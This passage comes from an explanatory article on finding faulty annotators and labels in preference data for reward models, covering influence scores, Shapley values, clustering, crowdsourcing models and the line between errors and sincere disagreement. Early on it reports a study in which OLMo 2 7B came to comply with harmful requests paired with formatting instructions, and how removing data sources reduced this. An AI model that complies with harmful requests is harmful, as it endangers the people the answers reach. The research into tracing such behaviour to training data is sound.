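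Retraining without an annotator avoids the approximations in influence functions, but the effect may be too small to measure. Suppose removing one of 200 annotators changes a reward model's choice on 2% of test pairs and raises its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Detecting that gain with 80% probability would require about 39,000 test pairs, and variation between training runs would add noise. Removing only one of two annotators who share a bias may also change little, as with the masked outliers described earlier.

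Larger data sources are easier to test. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied how OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction during preference training. The researchers averaged the differences in internal activations between harmful answers and refusals. They ranked 378,000 training pairs by how closely the activation difference between the accepted and rejected responses matched that average.

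Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Twenty language models had written the responses, and removing the data from the four worst reduced harmful answers by 84%. This suggests that dropping a source can work better than picking out its worst examples, but dropping the four models may also have removed more data. If the models contributed equally, those four would account for at least 76,000 pairs. The models also supplied responses rather than judgements, so the result doesn't show that dropping the worst annotators would work.

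### Scoring each vote

When several people judge the same pair, ordinary influence gives the combined label a single score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function*, divide that score among the votes. They developed the method for labelling rules, but it applies to people too.

With a majority-vote model, each vote contributes an equal share of the training loss. Suppose three of five annotators choose the left response, and the reward model gives left a probability of 0.8. Each vote for left has a residual of 0.2 and each vote for right has a residual of 0.8. Dividing by five gives 0.04 and 0.16. If the trusted validation labels favour left on similar pairs, each vote for left scores −0.04 and each vote for right scores +0.16, before multiplying by a factor that all the votes share. Ordinary influence gives only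 the total, +0.20, which doesn't show that the two annotators who chose right caused the harm.

Summing the vote scores by annotator gives a score for each annotator, and summing them by pair recovers the ordinary influence. All the votes on a pair use the same gradient of the margin, so scoring each vote takes almost no extra computation. For label models that combine votes in more complicated ways, such as Dawid and Skene's, the researchers first fit a simpler model in which the votes do add up.

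On 13 datasets, the scores identified rules' wrong votes with an average precision of 0.84 under majority voting, compared with 0.64 for a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the same validation data. With Dawid and Skene's model instead of majority voting, the scores' average precision was 0.70. The other two baselines measured disagreement with the combined label and with the trained model. With Dawid and Skene's model, these two scored identically on every dataset, so they probably weren't ranking the votes at all. The nearest-neighbour comparison is therefore the fairest.

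Removing harmful votes also improved the trained model more than removing whole examples or whole rules. With majority voting, removing votes lowered the average test loss from 0.78 to 0.51, while removing examples lowered it to 0.66 and removing rules to 0.67. A source may therefore be harmful overall and still have useful votes. However, people are less predictable than rules, which make the same mistake whenever their conditions apply, so people's wrong votes may be harder to identify.

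### Shapley values for annotators

The Shapley value, the game theory concept behind Data Shapley, can also score annotators. An annotator's score is the average change in the model's performance when their labels are added to those of a group of other annotators, taken over all possible groups. Unlike leaving one annotator out, this can detect two people with the same bias, because some groups contain only one of them.

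In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) point out that exact Shapley values often take exponential time to compute. Twenty annotators can form about a million groups, and each group would need its own reward model. Sampling some of the groups takes less computation but adds noise to the values.

The result can also depend on how the team defines a source. Suppose one, two and three batches of labels bring a model to 50%, 75% and 87.5% of its best possible performance. Annotator A supplies one batch and annotator B two. B's Shapley value is 56.25 points, but if B splits the two batches between two accounts, the accounts' values add up to 58.3. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) removes this advantage by adding up the values of individual examples instead. Even with its fast approximation, the number of model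 evaluations grows slightly faster than the number of examples, which would require a great deal of computation for a large reward model.

A low value may also reflect a small or unlucky batch of labels. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) examines how much a provider's value varies when the provider supplies a new sample of the same size.

### Finding a bias that nobody has named

Most of these methods need a validation or test set that can reveal the fault. Clustering can help a team that doesn't know what to look for. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses clustering to find errors in models.

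For preference labels, it could work like this:

1. Give each training label a row of numbers that records its influence on each of, say, 1,000 validation labels.
2. Group the labels whose rows are similar. These labels push the reward model in the same direction, even if their prompts have nothing in common.
3. Have people read examples from each group and describe what they share.

For example, labels that favour longer responses would tend to lower the loss on validation pairs where the longer response won and raise it on the others. The validation labels don't have to be right, because a wrong one changes the same column in every row and hardly affects which rows are similar.

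The longer response is often better, so a group of labels that favour length can't be treated as a list of errors. Comparing labels by annotator code can show who favours length unusually often. If 57% of all labels fall into the "longer" group and one annotator's share is 75% of 100 randomly assigned pairs, that annotator is 3.6 standard errors above the overall rate.

Goodfire tried a version that compares activations instead of gradients. It produced clusters for formatting, longer greetings and compliance with harmful requests. The compliance cluster was not specific to requests with formatting instructions, and the researchers don't claim that clustering alone would have revealed the fault they had studied.

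### Shared pairs and similar pairs

Dawid and Skene's crowdsourcing model compares the votes of people who judged the same pair. It can flag a doubtful vote even if no other pair in the dataset is similar, but pairs that only one person judged give it no evidence. Attribution compares a label with those on similar pairs, so it can assess an annotator who shares no pairs with anyone. It relies on the reward model to determine which pairs are similar.

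Comparing annotators' labels on the same pair gives much stronger evidence per label than the weak detector does. In the earlier example, one annotator is wrong 30% of the time in a group that is wrong 10% of the time. If errors are independent, two ordinary annotators disagree on 18% of pairs, while the error-prone annotator and an ordinary one disagree on 34%. With 50 shared pairs, this difference is 2.9 standard errors. The weak detector needs about 1,000 labels to reach 3.1 standard errors. Combining both kinds of evidence could give about 4.2.

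### Combining the two

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, extend the Crowd-BT model by replacing its item scores with a language model's predictions. Let p be the probability the model gives to an annotator's choice, and η the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The method sets each annotator's reliability, η, to the average of w over all of their labels, where w is the probability that a recorded label is correct. It then trains the model with w as the weight on the recorded label and 1 − w on the opposite one, and repeats. If the model gives a recorded label a probability p of 0.3, that label has an 89% chance of being correct when the annotator's reliability is 0.95 and a 34% chance when it is 0.55.

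On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators in its training data, this raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 36.7% with standard DPO to 41.1%, and Mistral 7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. These gains don't show how much the annotator codes helped, because win rates also rose by 3.3 and 7.0 points on other datasets without codes, where the researchers treated all the labels as one person's work. Running the method on MultiPref without the codes would show how much they contribute.

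The larger gain also depends on setting the initial reliability to 0.9, since three other starting values gave gains of only 2.4 to 2.9 points. In a separate test, the method accurately estimated the reliability of two simulated annotators, but their extra errors were random rather than systematic.

*RE-PO* uses the model's confidence in a label, not the label's influence. None of these experiments tests whether adding influence scores to a crowdsourcing model identifies unreliable annotators better than confidence does. Chong and colleagues' dissenting-worker method, which inserts one person's real mistakes into the data, would be a suitable test.

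Ghafouri and colleagues score annotators by how often they contradict themselves. This can identify careless annotators without a reward model or pairs labeled by more than one person, but an annotator who always prefers longer responses would look reliable.

### When annotator scores mislead

Annotators who label few samples often get extreme scores. When Huang and colleagues estimated annotator reliability in two preference datasets, most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of those below 0.4 had labelled very few samples, so their scores were weak evidence of their ability.

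One remedy is to pull each annotator's score towards the group average by adding imaginary labels. With 100 extra labels flagged at the group's rate of 22%, the score of an annotator with 5 of 10 labels flagged drops from 50% to 24.5%. The score of an annotator with 520 of 2,000 flagged drops only from 26% to 25.8%.

More labels don't help identify careless annotators if annotators receive different kinds of prompt. Suppose an ordinary annotator gets mostly medical questions, on which the detector flags 24.4% of correct labels instead of 20%. This person's flag rate would be 26%, the same as the careless annotator's, and 2,000 labels would make the team more confident in a false accusation. The team should compare annotators on the same kinds of prompt or assign prompts at random.

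If only one annotator labels a topic, there is nobody to compare them with. Chew and colleagues could separate difficult items from error-prone annotators because all four annotators had judged the same items.

*RE-PO* has the same weakness as Crowd-BT, even on identical prompts, because a single reliability score per person can't represent a preference for longer responses. The annotator model in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) has the same limit. Scoring each person separately on different kinds of pair would help, but each score would be based on fewer labels.

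Without codes identifying the annotators, a combined method has to treat them all alike. In the *RE-PO* example, merging equal numbers of labels from the two annotators gives a shared reliability of 0.75. The disputed label then has a 56% chance of being correct, whoever made it. Clustering may suggest groups of labels with a common bias, but it can't show whether they came from one person or fifty.

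If all annotators share a bias equally, e equals f for each of them and every average influence score is zero, even with a perfect validation set. That validation set could still separate individual wrong labels from right ones, so averaging by annotator discards useful information in this case.

Careful annotators may even look unreliable when they are in the minority. Suppose the model has learned the majority's bias and gives a careful annotator's correct choices a probability of 0.3. With the model held fixed, *RE-PO* would lower its estimate of that annotator's reliability from 0.9 to 0.79, 0.62 and 0.41 over three rounds. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

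Removing sources may not help with such widespread habits either. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested attribution methods on the ordinary behaviours of an OLMo assistant. For most behaviours, no method worked better than removing documents at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling", yet removing the 10% that each method selected didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. Training on a narrow part of the data reproduced most of the assistant's general behaviours, so the model could still learn them from the documents that remained.

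## Separating errors from genuine differences in preference

A label can conflict with a validation set because the annotator made a mistake or because they wanted different qualities in a response. Influence scores do not distinguish between these cases. In their study of valuable preference data, Zhang and colleagues point out that using an ordinary influence function means assuming the validation set is always correct.

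### A minority that prefers short answers

Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a short response and a detailed one, both equally accurate, and that 80% of annotators prefer detail while 20% sincerely prefer brevity. Each pair gets one label from a random annotator, so the reward model learns to prefer the detailed response with probability 0.80, a reward margin of 1.39.

The team collects five labels for each pair in a validation set of similar pairs and keeps the majority vote. The short response wins only 5.8% of these votes. By the earlier formula for a cell of similar pairs, each of the 200 training labels for the short response scores about +0.0007, and each of the 800 others scores about −0.0002. A filter that removes every label with a harmful (positive) score therefore removes all of the minority's labels and only those. The scores would be the same if everyone preferred detail but chose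 the short response by mistake 20% of the time.

The remaining labels are unanimous, so further training pushes the probability towards 1. Flipping the 200 labels has the same effect. If training stops when the probability reaches 0.98, the loss on the validation set falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and the team will probably conclude that the filter worked. But the loss on individual labels from new annotators, 20% of whom still prefer brevity, rises from 0.50 to 0.80.

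The detailed response already had the higher score, so the filter doesn't change which response wins in these pairs. But it raises the bonus for detail from 1.39 points to 3.89, which does harm when detail competes with another quality, such as correctness. If a correct answer earns 3 points more than a wrong one, a short correct answer beats a detailed wrong one by 1.61 points before the filter and loses by 0.89 after it.

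Filters that remove whole annotators have a similar problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on two datasets with known spammers and found that they often removed sincere people who disagreed with the majority. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best, even though 15% of annotators in one dataset and 19% in the other were spammers. The filters tended to look for erratic answers, but most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time.

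Data valuation can also disadvantage minorities. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) found that one version of Data Shapley often gave lower values to records from under-represented groups.

### Why people disagree about AI responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten causes, which can overlap. They judged that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

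In 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, a response contained a factual error or similar fault. These are the cases where a label is most likely to be wrong, although two annotators may notice the same error and differ on how much it matters. The percentages are approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately on what caused each disagreement (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

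Ordinary reward models don't reliably show which pairs people disagree about. When Zhang and colleagues used a small reward margin to predict disagreement, their Bradley-Terry models had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. They also trained a model on every annotator's label to predict both the average reward for a response and how much it varies between people. This raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 without reducing accuracy, but these scores are still too low to identify sincere dissent reliably.

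An AI judge is no better as a source of validation labels, because it picked a winner about as often in the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed (74%) as in those on which they agreed (73%).

### Asking annotators to check their own reasons

The most direct attempt to separate errors from valid variation is the VariErr dataset. To build it, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, had four trained annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators worked in two rounds:

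1. They labelled 500 items, choosing more than one label if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each choice. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgements.

A label counts as an error if no annotator who chose it still accepts their own explanation for it. In one item, annotators read that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and judged whether it follows that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradicts" because the text gives a price in cents, but rejected that explanation in a second round. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label is therefore an error under this rule, but it would not be if the majority of the other annotators decided.

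Of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items, 129 were errors. After these were removed, the items still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each, so some disagreement remained. The researchers drew the items from a collection chosen for disagreement, so ordinary data should have less disagreement.

They then tested how well different scores found the 129 errors:

| Score | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
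|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.147 | 15% |
| GPT-3.5, reading the explanations | 0.176 | 21% |
| Datamaps (average probability of the label during training) | 0.228 | 24% |
| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 0.313 | 46% |
| Number of 100 crowdworkers who chose the label | 0.325 | 35% |
| Number of the four annotators who chose it | 0.408 | 42% |
| Approvals from the other annotators | 0.465 | 47% |

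GPT-4 nearly matched the annotators' approvals in the top 100 but did much worse over the whole list. Datamaps, which resembles the training-based scores described earlier, was only modestly better than chance on its own. Ranking labels by how many of the four annotators chose them, and using Datamaps to break ties, gave the highest average precision, 0.504. The researchers did not test influence functions.

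Later results don't show clear progress. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, had an average precision of 0.268. The comparison with GPT-4 isn't quite fair, because these models judged model-written explanations instead of the annotators' own. All four are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

Zuo and colleagues also trained small models to predict how the answers of 100 crowdworkers would be split on an item. Removing the errors that VariErr's annotators had found made the predictions worse. One possible reason is that the crowdworkers made mistakes too, so a model trained on cleaner labels matched their answers less closely.

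### One shared truth or several

Chew and colleagues built a statistical model for this problem and applied it to VariErr. The version with one shared truth adds up the three sources of error introduced at the start:

log-odds of a correct label = baseline + item difficulty + annotator tendency + momentary lapse

A baseline log-odds of 2.2 means that a typical annotator labels a typical item correctly 90% of the time. If a hard item and an error-prone annotator each lower the log-odds by 1, the chance of a correct label falls to 77% with either one and 55% with both. An annotator lapses when they label an item differently from how they usually would, so measuring lapses requires the same person to label the same item more than once.

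In the other version, each annotator has a personal truth, combining a shared interpretation with a stable individual one. A label is wrong only if it doesn't express what that annotator believes, so Chew and colleagues also counted the labels that annotators themselves later rejected.

Whether ambiguous items seem more prone to error depends on whether an error means a departure from the consensus or a label that the annotator later rejects. Compared with items that had one accepted label, items with more than one had nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus, but only 0.68 times the odds that an annotator would later reject their own label. The ninefold increase is partly automatic, because when an item has two accepted labels, some annotators will choose the one that isn't the consensus. The lower odds of self-rejection are more informative, since they suggest that people stood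 by their reading of ambiguous items.

To choose between the versions, Chew and colleagues examined who accepted whose labels:

log-odds that a judge accepts a label = constant + labeller + judge + item + labeller–judge pair

It is reasonable to assume one shared truth if acceptance varies mostly between items, because the disagreement then comes from difficult items. Individual truths are the better assumption if acceptance varies mostly between labellers and between pairs of people, since some annotators then consistently see things alike. The estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers.

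Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe VariErr better, but these numbers support that conclusion only weakly. The variances for labellers and pairs are much smaller than the variance for items. The large variance for judges may only mean that some people approve explanations more readily than others. In four of the 16 labeller–judge pairs, people are judging their own work, which could account for some of the variance between pairs. The researchers also caution that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

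The full test needs people to judge each other's labels, and preference datasets rarely include those judgments. A team could try a simpler split on MultiPref, between items and annotators only.

### Should disagreement be kept or corrected?

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing a single winner discards valid answers. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one response.

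The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-approved response. Participants could also accept two responses and still prefer one of them. Their written reasons, which sometimes drew on local or cultural knowledge, support the argument better than the 79% figure does.

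*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) examined 100 disagreements over whether tweets were sexist, and classed 69% as valid differences of opinion. A disagreement counted as valid if someone could explain and justify the minority label. This is a generous standard, since people can often justify a label afterwards.

Others treat some labels as wrong. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) accepts disagreement about how much better a response is, but treats logically inconsistent labels as errors. If any label that reverses the accepted order counts as inconsistent, all 200 labels from the people who prefer short answers would be errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends different remedies for different problems, such as fact-checking when annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer,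 and specific guidelines when harmlessness conflicts with helpfulness.

Two recent methods treat minority preferences very differently. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which concerns image generators, identifies "problematic minority samples" and suppresses them. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for minority groups using only the labels that conflict with a general reward model, about a third to a half of the group's data. The first method could therefore suppress as harmful the labels that are most useful to the second.

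The guidelines can settle many of these cases, but only if they cover the disputed point. If they state that the shorter of two equally accurate answers is better, the 80% who chose detail are wrong. If they don't cover length, the team has no basis for calling either group's labels errors. In that case, as Coyne argued, whether the team can overrule its annotators depends on the annotators' role.

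### Evidence that could tell them apart

No single check separates every kind of mistake from a sincere preference:

| Reason for the label | Same person judges the pair again | Explanation | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | Usually changes | Author later rejects it | Helps only if the facts differ |
| Misread guidelines | Usually stays | Cites the wrong criterion | Doesn't help |
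| Missed factual error | Often stays | May praise the false claim | Reveals the mistake |
| Sincere preference | Usually stays | Cites the preference | Finds no mistake |

Repeat labelling would distinguish preference from random error in the 200 labels for short answers. People who prefer brevity would nearly always choose the short answer again, while people who chose it by mistake, at a random error rate of 20%, would choose it again only 20% of the time. If 60% of the labels stayed the same, about half of the 200 would reflect a stable preference.

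New annotators can't replace the original ones in this test. Even if every label was sincere, new annotators would call about 80% of the flagged labels wrong, compared with 32% of a random sample, because 80% of people prefer detail. Min and colleagues had new people check their flagged labels, so some of the labels they judged wrong may reflect differences in taste.

Repeated ratings can also show that no preference existed. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 57% of these to people having no real opinion. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

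Consistency has limits as evidence, because an annotator can be consistently biased or consistently misread an instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of always taking "helpful" to mean "informative". They also found that more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter based on consistency could therefore remove lenient annotators as well as careless ones.

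Annotators' explanations can reveal a misread rule. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen et al., 2025) sorted the explanations in VariErr and a similar dataset by type of reasoning. In some cases, two annotators both noted that the first sentence didn't mention something, but one chose "neither" and the other "contradicts". They had read the text the same way but disagreed about which label applied, which a clearer guideline could fix. Annotators also had lasting habits. One VariErr annotator relied on inferences from background knowledge in 30% of explanations and another in 14%.

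Annotators should write their reasons when they choose a label, because later reasons may be invented, as in Wu's experiment.

Checking facts is the clearest way to tell an error from a preference, but it works only when the choice depends on a factual claim. A fact check can show that an annotator preferred a false answer, but not whether they knew it was false. If the annotator changes the label after seeing the evidence, the original label was a mistake by their own standard. If they still prefer the false answer because it is friendlier or easier to read, the preference is sincere, and the label is an error only if the guidelines put accuracy first.
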